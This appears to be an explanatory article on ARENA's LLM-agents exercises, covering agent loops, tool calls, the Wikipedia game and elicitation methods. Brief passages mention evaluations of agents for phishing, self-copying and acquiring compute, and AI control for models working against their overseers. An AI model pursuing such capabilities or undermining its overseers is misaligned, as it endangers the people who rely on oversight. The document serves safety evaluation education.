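# The ARENA exercise set on building LLM agents (section 3.4)

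## What the exercise set is and where it came from

"LLM Agents" is exercise set 3.4 in the free online curriculum of ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a London bootcamp that trains people for technical work on AI safety. The learner starts with a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and writes the Python program that turns it into an agent. The program sends the model instructions, carries out the action it chooses, and sends back the result to get the next action. The learner then has the agent play the Wikipedia game, in which it must get from one Wikipedia article to another using only the links in each article. In the rest of the exercises, the learner changes the prompts and tools so that the same model plays better.

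### Agents, scaffolds and elicitation

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. If someone asks it which files in a folder are the largest, it can at most describe a command that would find them. An LLM agent is a language model run in a loop by a program that carries out the actions the model chooses and shows it the results. The agent can run the command, read the output and answer the question.

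The scaffold is everything around the model that makes it an agent, including the loop, the prompts, the tools and the memory. In the folder example, it includes the instruction telling the model it may use commands, the function that executes them, and the stored record of earlier commands and their output. It does not include the model's weights, the numbers set in training. Two teams can therefore put the same model into different scaffolds and get agents of very different ability. *Auto-Enhance*, a post about a benchmark for LLM agents, says that what an agent can do depends heavily on its scaffold. It gives ReAct, a method in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action, as one example of a scaffold.

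Elicitation means changing the prompts, tools or scaffold, but not the weights, to get a model's best performance. Suppose an agent playing the Wikipedia game keeps returning to the same three articles. The learner adds a list of the pages already visited to the prompt, and the agent reaches its target. The model hasn't changed, so it was already capable of the task, and the first scaffold kept it from succeeding.

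An agentic evaluation scores what a model achieves over many steps with tools, whereas an ordinary test scores a single answer. An early example came from ARC Evals, now called METR. According to *Reproducing ARC Evals’ recent report on language model agents*, the group combined models such as GPT-4 with software that let them execute commands and use a browser, then gave the agents 12 computer tasks, ranging from looking up information on Wikipedia to conducting a phishing campaign. The group wanted to know how close the agents came to making money, obtaining computing power, copying themselves and adapting to changes around them. A multiple-choice question can show that a model knows how a phishing campaign works, but only a test with tools and many steps can show whether it could run one.

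People who test models for safety need to know how to build agents because a poor scaffold can hide what a model is able to do. For example, a model that can repair faulty programs might fail to do so because its scaffold cuts off every error message after the first line. An evaluator who then concluded that the model cannot repair programs would be wrong. Such errors mostly underestimate the model, since success shows that it has the ability, while failure may be due to either the model or the scaffold. In tests for dangerous abilities, a company might decide to release a model because it failed, and someone with a better scaffold could then bring out the ability without retraining the model.

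It is less clear how much time evaluators should spend on scaffolds. Apollo Research, which runs evaluations professionally, says in *An Opinionated Evals Reading List* that it is important to understand how people build LLM agents. But it recommends that most evaluators, and especially individuals, use the best public scaffold available and change it little, because refining their own can take a lot of time and the leading AI companies probably have better agents internally anyway. If they do, an outside evaluator's finding that a model cannot do something is weaker evidence than it appears, even with the best public scaffold. The advice is compatible with a short exercise set in which people build one simple agent by hand, since an evaluator who borrows a scaffold still has to work out whether it caused a failure.

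### ARENA and the order of chapter 3

ARENA teaches in person at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office in Shoreditch that houses AI safety organisations, training programmes and independent researchers. In mid-2026, it invited applications for its ninth iteration, scheduled for 5 October to 6 November. The programme lasts five weeks. The first week is optional and reviews neural networks. The next three cover transformers and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), reinforcement learning, and evaluations, with a week for each. Participants spend the final week on their own project. On most days they work through structured exercises in pairs. ARENA pays no stipend, but it covers travel, accommodation and food for about 30 people.

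ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth iteration, in May and June 2026, and made 30 offers. The exercises are free and open to anyone, and ARENA keeps a Slack group for people who study them independently. A reader attempting 3.4 alone should be able to program in Python. ARENA looks for linear algebra, calculus and probability in applicants, but these matter far more in the earlier chapters, where learners build and train neural networks, than in 3.4, where they write an agent around a model that is already trained.

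Section 3.4 is the fourth section of chapter 3 in the ARENA curriculum. Chapter 0 covers the fundamentals of deep learning, chapter 1 transformers and interpretability, chapter 2 reinforcement learning, and chapter 3 LLM evaluations. Chapter 3 opens with an introduction to evaluations, in which learners practise threat modelling by working out how a model might cause harm and what a test would have to measure to give warning of it. Learners then write a pipeline that uses one LLM to generate test questions in bulk for others, and run evaluations with Inspect, an open-source library from the UK AI Security Institute. Section 3.4 covers LLM agents, and the chapter closes with AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against the people in charge of it.

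By the time they reach 3.4, learners who take the chapter in order have designed a test, filled it with questions and run it on a model. They have also sent requests to a model from their own code. In the multiple-choice work, they tested a model answering questions, and the surrounding program did little more than pass on the questions and collect the answers. In 3.4 they test a model together with a program they have written, so a bad score may be due to their own code.

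### When ARENA added the set, and who wrote it

The third iteration of ARENA, in the first quarter of 2024, had no week on evaluations. In July 2024, when ARENA called for applicants to the fourth, it announced that it was adding one, and that participants would build a multiple-choice benchmark before moving on to agents, "how to build them and how to evaluate them". The new week ran from 16 to 22 September. ARENA's impact report on that iteration lists "implementing LLM agents" and "scaffolding LLM agents" among the week's topics. These correspond closely to the two halves of 3.4, so the agent exercises appear to date from the third quarter of 2024. The name of their GitHub repository, callummcdougall/ARENA_3.0, can be misleading, because the third iteration finished before the evaluations chapter existed.

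ARENA said it added the new week because evaluations had become a crucial part of AI safety and it knew of no high-quality teaching material on safety evaluations. In the discussion under the July call, the organisers added that technical jobs in safety evaluation at AI companies were increasing rapidly, as were governance roles. They also said the work had "a lot of minefields for producing false or misleading results", which they considered an especially good argument for a proper curriculum. A weak scaffold is one way an evaluation can produce such results.

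Neither the July call nor the impact report names an author for section 3.4. For the fourth iteration, ARENA lists Chloe Li as programme lead and curriculum designer and James Hindmarch as a second curriculum designer. The evaluations week was the main new content of that iteration, so the two very likely had a large part in the chapter, though somebody else may have written the agent exercises.

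In the repository's README, the maintainers describe the chapter as joint work with Apollo Research, which has its offices in the same London building. Apollo's reading list recommends section 3.2, on dataset generation, as an improved method for having models write evaluations, and declares Apollo's involvement in that section. The list's section on LLM agents doesn't include 3.4, but this is weak evidence about whether Apollo worked on it, because a reading list of papers has no particular reason to include an introductory exercise. Apollo's share in the agent exercises is therefore unknown.

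Programmers who later adapted the exercises refer back to the ARENA repository. yarv gives "the Chapter 3.4 LLM Agents exercise from ARENA 3.0" as the starting point for *wikigame-agent*, a standalone program that plays the Wikipedia game. A later port credits "Callum McDougall and contributors". McDougall founded ARENA, and the repository is under McDougall's GitHub account, so it is natural to read the phrase as credit for the whole collection, not as a claim that McDougall wrote 3.4.

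The current text may not be the one that the first participants worked through. After the September 2024 run, ARENA concluded that the week should spend less time on prompting models by hand and more on agentic evaluations and the infrastructure for running them. It planned to reorder the content, clarify key concepts and add harder exercises. ARENA has also changed how it describes the week. In 2024, participants were to learn how to build and evaluate agents, while the call for the ninth iteration refers to building agents and eliciting behaviour from them. The newer wording describes 3.4 better, because learners spend the second half of the set improving an agent.

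### The new website and the additions of 2026

Until early 2026, most people who studied the exercises online read them on pages built with Streamlit, a tool for turning Python scripts into simple websites, with separate pages for the different chapters. ARENA then moved everything to one site, learn.arena.education. *New ARENA material*, the post announcing the move, calls the site a drop-in replacement. Its pages are generated directly from the files in the same GitHub repository, which are arranged as before, so the move itself did not change 3.4. The site also has a planner that divides the material into weeks and days, and a sidebar where learners can ask an LLM about an exercise or download the text to use with another.

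The same post revises ARENA's advice on getting help from AI. Earlier versions of the course told learners to do the exercises without a coding assistant, on the grounds that writing certain calculations out by hand was the way to understand them. The new advice leans towards letting more people use LLMs to move through the material quickly and write out only the exercises that seem worth it. Learners need some judgement to apply this to 3.4, because a current model can produce a working agent loop in seconds, and a learner who accepts the code without reading it won't understand any better why the agent fails.

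The website launched with what ARENA called the biggest expansion of its material to date. Almost all of the new material is outside section 3.4. Three of the eight new exercise sets joined the interpretability chapter, and the other five form a new chapter 4, Alignment Science, by McDougall. One of those five, "Investigator Agents", continues from 3.4. In it, learners use Inspect to build a small version of Petri, a tool in which one model plays a user and probes another for bad behaviour over a long conversation.

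Hindmarch later wrote material on AI control for Chapter 3. ARENA first taught it in the evaluations week of June 2026, and it was optional in the ninth iteration that autumn. ARENA had also planned case studies in evaluation, which the call for the ninth iteration lists among its topics. It hoped to hire a full-time content developer during 2026 to keep the whole curriculum up to date, which staff and contributors had until then done alongside their other work.

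The Streamlit pages remain online so that old links still work, but ARENA has stopped updating them. Anyone who reaches 3.4 through a link from 2024 or 2025 may be reading an outdated copy.

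## How the agent loop and tool calls work

To use a calculator, a model writes a request in a format that the scaffold recognises, and the scaffold does the calculation and sends back the result. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides this exchange into five steps. The scaffold sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, the model returns a tool call, the scaffold runs the matching code, the scaffold sends the output back, and the model replies with an answer or more tool calls. An agent repeats these steps until it finishes or runs out of turns.

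### The loop in ten lines

In pseudocode, the whole loop looks like this:

```
messages = [instructions, goal]
repeat up to max_steps times:
    reply = model(messages, tool_descriptions)
    add reply to messages
    if reply contains no tool calls:
        return reply.text
    for each call in reply.tool_calls:
        result = run(call.name, call.arguments)
        add (call.id, result) to messages
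return "step limit reached"
```

The variable `messages` holds the message history. The model keeps no state between requests, so the scaffold sends the entire history each time, along with the tool descriptions. If the reply is plain text, the loop takes it as the final answer and stops. If the reply contains tool calls, the scaffold runs the functions, adds the results to the history and calls the model again.

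Beginners easily leave out the fourth line, which stores the model's own reply. The next request then contains a tool result without the matching call, and the provider will normally reject the request. For reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply, OpenAI requires programmers to send back any reasoning items that came with a tool call, together with the call's output, so the scaffold must store those items too.

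Some tasks need a different stopping condition. In the Wikipedia game, the scaffold can check after every move whether the agent has reached the target article, so the loop can end without a message from the model saying the task is finished.

### What a tool consists of

A tool has a name, a description, an argument schema and a function. The description explains what the tool does and when to use it, the schema lists the inputs and their types, and the function is the ordinary code that does the work. The scaffold sends the model everything except the function. For a calculator that can only multiply, the model might receive this:

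```json
{
  "name": "multiply",
  "description": "Multiply two whole numbers and return the product.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "x": {"type": "integer", "description": "First number"},
      "y": {"type": "integer", "description": "Second number"}
    },
    "required": ["x", "y"]
  }
}
```

A tool's function can be a single line of Python that returns `x * y`. Programmers who use Inspect don't have to write the JSON that describes the tool to the model. Inspect generates it from the function's type annotations and comments, so it requires both. The example in the UK AI Security Institute's *Custom Tools* is a short Python function that adds two integers, with a comment describing each one.

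The model has only this text to go on, so vague wording leads to bad calls. OpenAI suggests asking whether an intern could use the function correctly given only the information the model gets. If the intern would have questions, the answers belong in the prompt. OpenAI also advises programmers not to make the model supply information their code already has. In the Wikipedia game, for example, the scaffold keeps track of which article the agent is on, so a tool for reading that article doesn't need its title as an argument. Long descriptions take up room in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once, and OpenAI charges for them as part of the input.

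### One multiplication, message by message

Suppose a learner gives an agent the `multiply` tool and asks it for 347 × 29. The history starts with two messages: an instruction to use the tool for arithmetic, and the question. The scaffold sends both messages and the description of `multiply` to the model.

The model replies with a tool call instead of an answer. The call contains the name `multiply`, the arguments `{"x": 347, "y": 29}` and an identifier, say `call_1`. In OpenAI's interface the arguments arrive as a JSON string, so the scaffold has to convert them into numbers before multiplying them. The scaffold adds the call to the history as the third message, looks up the function named `multiply`, runs it and gets 10,063. It adds this number as the fourth message, labelled `call_1`.

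The scaffold now sends all four messages back to the model, including the question, the model's tool call and the result. The model replies that 347 × 29 is 10,063. This fifth message contains no tool call, so the loop ends. The scaffold has sent the model two requests and run one function.

The identifier matters because a model can make several calls in one reply, and OpenAI advises programmers to write their code as if it always will. If the learner also asks for 512 × 18, the model may call `multiply` twice at once. The scaffold then has two results, 10,063 and 9,216, and the second calculation may finish first. Without identifiers, the model could match each product to the wrong question, and the program would not crash to reveal the mistake.

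Providers have different rules for returning results. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a program that uses its Claude models must put the result in a user-role message, labelled with the call's identifier. Any ordinary text in that message must come after the results, or Anthropic's server rejects the request. According to a passage on replaying recorded runs in the UK AI Security Institute's *Custom Agents*, Mistral, another model provider, gives the identifier "null" to every call for which the model left it out. If one reply contains several such calls, Inspect has to match each call to its execution by comparing function names and, if necessary, arguments.

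### What goes wrong in a first agent

A first agent often crashes because the model sends bad arguments. It may leave out `y`, or send "twenty-nine" where the function needs a number. If the scaffold passes these straight to Python, the program stops with an error that never reaches the model. A better scaffold catches the error and returns a message such as "missing required argument y" as the result of the call. The model can then correct the call on its next turn. Anthropic tells developers that Claude will retry two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user. It also says that invalid calls usually mean the model had too little information, and that the best remedy during development is a more detailed tool description.

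OpenAI also offers a strict mode, which makes the model's calls reliably follow the schema, and recommends always turning it on. Strict mode prevents the model from leaving out `y`, but a call with the wrong value for `y`, such as 347 × 92, still follows the schema.

A tool can also fail when its arguments are fine. The original Wikipedia exercise used the Python package `wikipedia`, and yarv, who turned the exercise into a standalone program, found that it crashed whenever Wikipedia limited requests. Wikipedia returned an HTML error page, which the package tried to read as JSON. The learner then saw an error about badly formed JSON, which gave little idea of the real cause. yarv replaced the package with code that retries, waiting longer after each failure, and reports a clear error if Wikipedia still returns something other than JSON.

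Whether the model should see a tool error depends on the agent's purpose. In Anthropic's example, a weather service is down, and the program passes the error to Claude, which tells the user that it can't get the forecast. This makes sense in a product, but an evaluator who did the same might record a network failure as a failure of the model. By default, Inspect therefore sends the model only the errors it could plausibly work around, such as a command that takes too long or a file it has no permission to read, as the UK AI Security Institute explains. An unexpected error, such as a lost connection to a remote service, stops that test item, and Inspect marks it as an error. The evaluator can then rerun the item instead of counting it against the model.

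Replies without a tool call also cause trouble. In the arithmetic example, such a reply could mean that the model has finished, or that it has worked out 347 × 29 without the calculator. In the second case, a correct answer would mislead a learner who wants to test tool use. Both OpenAI's interface and Inspect let the programmer force the model to call a particular tool. yarv's program does this at each new article, where the agent has to read the page before it moves.

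A model may also write that it is about to use a tool and then fail to call it. The ten-line loop would treat this sentence as the final answer and stop. Inspect's ready-made agent, `react()`, avoids this by giving the model an extra tool called `submit`. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *ReAct Agent*, the loop ends when the model calls `submit`. If the model replies without any tool call, the agent sends it a message asking it to continue, or to submit its answer if it has finished. A learner can add the same safeguard to a handwritten loop in a few lines.

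The opposite failure is an agent that never stops. It might repeat a failing call or move back and forth between two Wikipedia articles. In 2024 documentation, the UK AI Security Institute advised evaluators to limit messages and execution time in nearly all agent evaluations. The cost of a long run rises faster than the number of steps because the scaffold sends the whole history every time. If each step adds as much text as the first request contained, the fortieth request is 40 times as long as the first, and the model processes 820 times as much text over the 40 steps as it did in the first request. Providers may charge less for text they have recently processed, but the history can still outgrow the context window.

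A message limit can fail if the scaffold keeps removing old messages to save space, because the count may never reach the limit. yarv at first had only a limit of 80 messages. The later version also has a limit of 40 moves, which the game itself counts, so the count continues when the scaffold clears the history between pages. The program also checks for short cycles. It warns the agent after the first one and ends the game after the second.

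### Inspect and the handwritten loop

ARENA's current notebook for 3.4 probably uses Inspect. yarv's program is built on Inspect, but yarv doesn't list a move to Inspect among the notable changes from the notebook. That would have been a larger change than most of those listed, which include new code for fetching Wikipedia articles. yarv also lists a display that lets people watch the game without opening Inspect's log viewer, which suggests that the notebook's users had relied on that viewer.

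It is less certain whether ARENA's first version, from 2024, called a model provider's API directly. For its fifth iteration, in May 2025, ARENA listed "using LLM APIs", Inspect and implementing LLM agents as separate topics in the evaluations week. Participants therefore covered both APIs and Inspect, but the list doesn't show which they used for their agents.

Inspect divides an evaluation into parts that the programmer can change separately. The library's introduction, the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, describes these parts as a dataset of questions with their correct answers, a solver that produces an answer, and a scorer that marks it. An agent is one kind of solver. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tool Basics* has a complete example similar to the multiplication above. Its dataset contains the question "What is 1 + 1?" and the answer 2, its solver is a model with an addition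 tool, and its scorer compares numbers. To test the multiplication agent, a learner would change the question, answer and tool but keep the scorer. yarv's program is divided in a similar way, with the game and its rules, the tools, the prompts and the agent loop in separate files, so a programmer can rewrite a prompt without changing the rules of the game.

Inspect can also run the loop with `generate_loop()`, which calls the model and executes its tool calls until the model makes no more. The same code works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and the evaluator chooses between them with one command-line option. Without Inspect, a learner would have to handle the differences between interfaces, sometimes even within one company. For example, GPT-6 Astra supports tool calls only through OpenAI's newer Responses interface, which formats results differently from the older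 Chat Completions interface. A loop written for the older interface would need changes to run that model with tools.

Inspect's logs may be its most useful feature for a learner whose agent has just failed. They record every request to the model, every tool call and the scoring, and the learner can read them in a browser. Professional evaluators study the same kind of record. *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* used Inspect to run nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks, ten times each, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them more than 10,000 words long. With a handwritten loop that prints only the final answer, the researchers could have scored the runs but not seen what the agents did.

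Even with all this available, writing the loop by hand is useful. The UK AI Security Institute notes that programmers wouldn't generally write an agent consisting only of a prompt and a tool loop, since `react()` is a more flexible version of the same thing. But it also lists reasons to write a custom loop, such as adding a step in which the model criticises its own work, or checking tool calls before running them. Each of these is a change at a particular point in the ten lines, and a learner who has written them knows where it goes. With Inspect, a programmer can write the loop and leave the model requests and tool execution to the library. Having built a loop also helps with reading the documentation. The shorter of two sample loops in *Custom Agents* uses two variables that it never defines, and someone who has built a loop before can work out what they should be.

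Experience with the loop also helps an evaluator notice settings that change a score. By default, `react()` allows the agent one attempt. If the evaluator raises this to three, Inspect scores each submission and lets the agent try again after a wrong one. An agent that gets 60% of its answers right with three attempts may do much worse with one, even with the same model, tools and questions.

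## The Wikipedia game agent and the elicitation methods

In the Wikipedia game, the agent has tools for reading and moving between articles instead of a calculator. In the sample game included with yarv's *wikigame-agent*, the 2026 port of this exercise, the agent has to get from the article on Canada to the one on Monty Python. The rules fit into a few lines of code, but the game is long enough for an agent to get lost, so better prompts and scaffolds can help.

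### The game as an agent task

The scaffold tracks the current page, the goal page and the path so far. The agent starts at Canada, with Monty Python as the goal and only Canada in the path. It has two tools, named `get_content` and `move_page` in the port. The first returns the text of the current article, and the second moves the agent to another article, given its title. In the sample output, the first move is to British Empire.

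The model can ask for any title it likes, including Monty Python on the very first turn, so `move_page` has to check that the move is legal:

```
function move_page(title):
    title = follow_redirects(title)
    if title is not in allowed_links(current_page):
        return "No link to that article. You are still on " + current_page
    current_page = title
    add title to path
    return "Moved to " + title
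```

After each successful move, the scaffold compares the current page with the goal and ends the game if they match. The redirect step matters because many Wikipedia titles forward to another article. For example, "UK" leads to United Kingdom, so a scaffold that compared only the spelling could reject a legal move.

The scaffold needs a rule for which links the agent may follow. Wikipedia's list of an article's links includes those in the navigation boxes at the bottom, which may be missing from the text the model reads. If the scaffold accepts these links, the agent can win by guessing one it hasn't seen. The scaffold also has to mark the links in the text, for instance with tags, because plain text doesn't show which words are links.

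In *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?*, Hickey, Knight and Bishop (2026) turned five language editions of Wikipedia into graphs, and they point out that an article doesn't always link back to the articles that link to it. An agent therefore can't always undo a move. English Wikipedia has over six million articles and nearly 300 million links between them, or roughly 50 links per article. An article about a country has far more.

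In the port, the model gets the titles of the current and goal pages and the text of the current article, but no separate list of links and no summary of the goal. The prompt in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) instead contains the path and a numbered list of links. It leaves out the article, partly because including it would more than double the length of the prompt. The model answers with a number, so it can't misspell a title. The port is closer to the way people play, since they can read the sentence around a link before clicking it. A model could do well in one version and badly in the other, so anyone comparing results needs to know which version it played.

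### Why the scaffold discards old articles

An article about a country can easily exceed 10,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. If every article has 10,000 tokens and the scaffold keeps them all, the requests for the first ten moves add up to 550,000 tokens, compared with 100,000 if it keeps only the current article. GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released two months before ARENA first taught the evaluations week, has a context window of 128,000 tokens, so it would run out of room on the thirteenth page. Many newer models have larger windows, but the extra text still costs money and can distract the model.

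The scaffold can either trim the history or rebuild it. Trimming removes the text of old articles and keeps everything else. A provider will normally reject a tool call that has no result, so the learner can't delete the old tool results but can replace each article with a short note that the text was there. Rebuilding starts a new history on every page, with only the instructions and the current state of the game. The port rebuilds after every successful move.

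A rebuilt history leaves out the text of earlier pages and the model's reasoning about them. Suppose the Canada page had links to both British Empire and United Kingdom, and the model chose British Empire because it seemed likely to cover British culture. After that move, the history no longer includes the other link or the reason for the choice. If the British Empire page is mostly about colonies and wars, the model may go back to Canada, where it started, because a modern country with its own television and film seems like a better route.

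### Better prompts

The first elicitation step changes only the wording of the scaffold's prompts. A beginner's prompt might name only the start and the goal. The model may then try to jump straight from Canada to Monty Python, or write out an entire route without making a move. A better prompt explains that the agent may follow only links in the current article, one at a time, and repeats the goal on every page.

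The reply to an illegal move is also a prompt. When a model named an article that was not on its list, Hickey and colleagues asked up to four more times, adding a paragraph that emphasised the task. They counted the articles visited, not the requests to the model, so these failures don't appear in their step counts. Recording both numbers would show a learner whether a new prompt reduces requests as well as steps. Better wording adds no requests and can prevent those caused by illegal moves.

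Advice about strategy probably helps models less than it used to. Experienced players often head for a broad article with many links, such as United Kingdom, before looking for anything specific. Ziomek and colleagues gave their models a one-sentence system prompt without this advice, yet Gemini 3 explicitly described the strategy in 72% of the games they inspected, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 94%. They inspected only 18 games per model, but the result suggests that the tip would be mostly redundant in a learner's prompt to a strong model.

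Shortening the prompt can work better than adding to it. In preliminary experiments, Hickey and colleagues found that every language model succeeded more often when they limited the number of link titles in its prompt. They capped the list at 500 titles for the GPT models and 200 for the others. Such a limit can remove the one link the agent needs. Ziomek and colleagues avoided this by calculating in advance how far each article was from the goal and, where a page had more than 50 links, showing only the 50 closest. This keeps the best move on the list but also removes many wrong ones, so the scaffold does part of the navigation. A learner playing on live Wikipedia doesn't have these distances.

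### ReAct

Even with clear rules, a model may pick the first link that seems related to Britain. ReAct makes it write down its reasoning before it chooses. In a simple version, the scaffold first sends a request in which the model may only write text, adds the text to the history, and then sends a second request for the move. This takes one extra model call per move. On the British Empire page, the model might write that Monty Python made television comedy for the BBC, so an article on modern Britain is more likely to lead there than one on a colonial war. With this reasoning in the history, it then moves to United Kingdom.

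The method comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which treated a thought as another kind of action. A thought changes nothing in the outside world but stays in the text that the model reads before its next step. The model wrote thoughts and actions in one stream, rather than in response to separate requests, by imitating a few worked examples in the prompt. A typical ReAct prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still has this form, with lines labelled "Thought" and "Action" and an "Observation" after each action. With structured tool calls, the scaffold no longer has to find the action in the model's prose.

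Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household tasks such as finding a sheet of paper and examining it under a desk lamp. ReAct completed 71% of the tasks with the best of six sets of examples and 57% on average across the six, so the choice of examples mattered a great deal. The same method without the written thoughts completed 45% at best.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this explanation. It attributes performance on tasks like ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the examples and the test problems, rather than to the alternation of thought and action or the content of the thoughts. That resemblance can't fully explain the gap between 71% and 45%, since the comparison prompts used the same examples with the thoughts removed. But the finding is a good reason not to expect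 a similar gain from a prompt that tells the model to think before each move and contains no worked games. A learner can test this by running the agent on the same set of games with and without the reasoning step.

ReAct agents can also get stuck in a loop, a weakness that matters in the Wikipedia game. When Yao and colleagues read failed attempts at answering questions, they often found the model repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

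### Reflexion

The README of the ARENA repository lists the next method as "inflexion", presumably a slip for Reflexion. Shinn, Cassano and colleagues (2023) designed Reflexion to keep agents from repeating a mistake when they retry a failed task. After each attempt, an evaluator, which can be a model or a simple rule, decides whether the agent succeeded. If it failed, a model reads the record of the attempt and writes down what went wrong. The scaffold then resets the task and adds this reflection to the prompt for the next attempt.

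In one of the paper's examples, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, looked for a lamp on another desk, and failed. In its reflection, the agent noted that there had been a lamp on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went straight to desk 1 and finished the task.

Shinn and colleagues added Reflexion to a ReAct agent and solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 consecutive trials. The ReAct agent without reflections stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials, so retries alone don't explain the result. However, the result isn't comparable with a single-attempt score, such as ReAct's 71%.

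In the game from Canada to Monty Python, a losing agent might conclude that it had spent too long among articles on colonial history and should have turned to television sooner. The scaffold would add this reflection to the prompt and restart the game from Canada. Retries use many more model calls. If each game takes 20 calls, three attempts take 60, and the reflections after the first two bring the total to 62. An evaluator can add more calls, but it needs none in the Wikipedia game because the scaffold can check whether the agent reached the goal.

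On WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find a product that fits a customer's request, Shinn and colleagues saw no sign that reflections improved performance and stopped after four trials. They concluded that Reflexion fails on tasks that need a lot of variety and exploration, and noted that in ALFWorld the agent can see which actions are possible. The Wikipedia game also shows the agent its options, as links on the page, but it has far more places to go than ALFWorld.

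The port has no option for reflecting on a lost game and playing it again. The closest feature is `check_path`, a tool for testing a route without moving, which yarv found unimplemented in ARENA's notebook. The tool is probably the notebook's own, much smaller version of Reflexion. The agent might propose British Empire, BBC, Monty Python, learn that the first link doesn't exist, and revise its plan before moving. The agent gets feedback during a game instead of after it, but each check requires a model call and some extra requests to Wikipedia.

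Checking a path also makes the game easier. Hickey and colleagues didn't let their players look beyond the current article, whereas an agent with `check_path` can test links on pages it hasn't visited. If its score goes up, the learner can't tell whether the agent got better at choosing links or just tried more of them. The port leaves the tool off by default, which keeps ordinary games comparable with one another.

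### Carrying history between pages

The last method restores some of the information the agent lost when the scaffold rebuilt its history. The simplest version is a list of the titles visited so far. On the British Empire article, the list would show that the agent came from Canada, but not why it left. A fuller record adds the reason for each move, perhaps in a sentence or two. Forty moves at 50 words each come to 2,000 words, far less than a single long article. The record needs no extra model calls if the scaffold reuses reasoning the model has already written, while generating a fresh summary would take one call per move.

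A list of titles is often not enough to keep an agent out of loops. Ziomek and colleagues included one in every prompt, but Gemini 3 still revisited pages in 66% of the games they inspected, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 61%. The researchers deliberately picked equal numbers of won and lost games, so these shares don't describe typical play. In nearly all the games with revisits, the model remarked that it had been there before, but it often kept alternating between neighbouring pages until it ran out of steps, so memory was evidently not the only problem.

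A record of why the agent left each page might help where titles don't. If the model can read that the agent left British Empire because it found nothing about television, it has a reason not to return. yarv recommends the port's version of this record, the `--notes` option, for long games in which the model would otherwise revisit ideas, but gives no figures.

A scaffold can also make loops impossible. Hickey and colleagues didn't allow their agents to return to any page they had visited. This doesn't rely on the model to avoid loops, but it also prevents sensible backtracking. An agent that goes from British Empire to a short article whose only link leads back to British Empire has lost the game.

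The port's cycle detection is milder and gives one warning before ending the game. The warning may achieve little, judging by Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, which usually detected that they were going in circles. Ending the game at least saves the calls that the agent would have made while looping.

### What the port shows about the exercise's age

Version 0.6.1 of the port offered three strategies. The `basic` strategy was an ordinary tool loop that reset the history after each successful move. The default, `react`, made the model read each new page and then asked for its reasoning and its move in a single response. The `history` strategy was `react` with a compact record of earlier moves carried from page to page.

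Version 0.7.1 of the port has a single loop, which works like the old `react`. The `--notes` option replaces `history`, and `basic` is gone. In the notebook, the learner added reasoning before a move to an agent that already worked, but the agent in this version doesn't work properly without it.

The change was practical because many current models reason before answering, without a special prompt. The learner only has to choose how much they reason, using the reasoning effort setting. yarv recommends at least "low" and warns that at "minimal" the agent "will flounder". For models that don't reason on their own, such as GPT-4o mini, both versions keep the two-step method as an option called `--proxy-reasoning`. It forbids tool calls in the first request and asks for the move in the second, which yarv says roughly doubles the model calls per move.

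The ReAct exercise is still useful for understanding what the setting does. A learner can run the same games with minimal effort, with minimal effort plus `--proxy-reasoning`, and with low effort. All three use the same model, so any difference in the results comes from elicitation.

The notebook's other weak point was the crash-prone `wikipedia` package, which yarv describes as unmaintained. The port's replacement identifies itself properly to Wikipedia and keeps a copy of each page only while the program runs, so an agent that revisits a page doesn't trigger another download. By the next run, an editor may have added or removed a link. Ziomek and colleagues avoided this problem by using a copy of Wikipedia from 23 June 2025 for every game. A learner comparing two prompts on the live site can reduce this risk by running them close together.

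## How well it prepares learners for agentic evaluations

ARENA surveys participants before the first day and again on the last day. In the eighth iteration (May and June 2026), 26 participants rated their own skills from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). ARENA reports that their average confidence in designing and building an LLM agent rose from 4.5 to 8.3. Only this question directly concerns section 3.4. The other figures, including those from the seventh iteration (January and February 2026), cover the whole evaluations week.

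| | Seventh iteration (29 people) | Eighth iteration (26 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in building an agent | no figure | 4.5 to 8.3 |
| Confidence in designing evaluations | 6.4 to 9.3 | 5.0 to 8.1 |
| Confidence in evaluations overall | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 |
| Estimated time to learn the week's content alone | 1.6 weeks | 1.3 weeks |
| Chose the week as their favourite part | 4 | 1 |

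### What the ratings can show

Without a comparison group, the ratings can't show how much of the gain came from 3.4. Participants answered the second survey a week after the evaluations week ended. By then they had also finished a project of their own, and some may have built agents for it. People with the same background who spent those five weeks writing agents at home might have gained as much.

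The starting scores are also uncertain. When ARENA asked the 2026 summer group how accurate their first ratings had been, most said they were about right, but a significant minority thought they had underestimated themselves. If that minority was right, the true gain was smaller than 3.8 points.

The ratings are still good evidence that participants left feeling able to build an agent, and they were probably right, since it is easy to see whether a simple loop runs. The ratings are much weaker evidence that participants could tell a fault in the scaffold from a limit of the model. ARENA could test this before and after the week by giving participants an agent that cuts off its error messages and counting how many find the problem. A group that hadn't taken the course could do the same test for comparison.

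Participants in the eighth iteration thought they would have needed 1.3 weeks to learn the evaluations content on their own, compared with 3.3 for reinforcement learning. This is encouraging for anyone working through 3.4 online, but the participants made these estimates after working in pairs with teaching assistants nearby. One of them said ARENA's main benefit was providing "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", which a person studying alone has to find elsewhere.

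### Criticisms of the week, and a proposal to replace it

Participants in the eighth iteration often found the evaluations exercises less polished than those of earlier weeks, and said they got less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. They also thought the pace could be tighter in places. Some wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including guidance on baselines and statistical significance.

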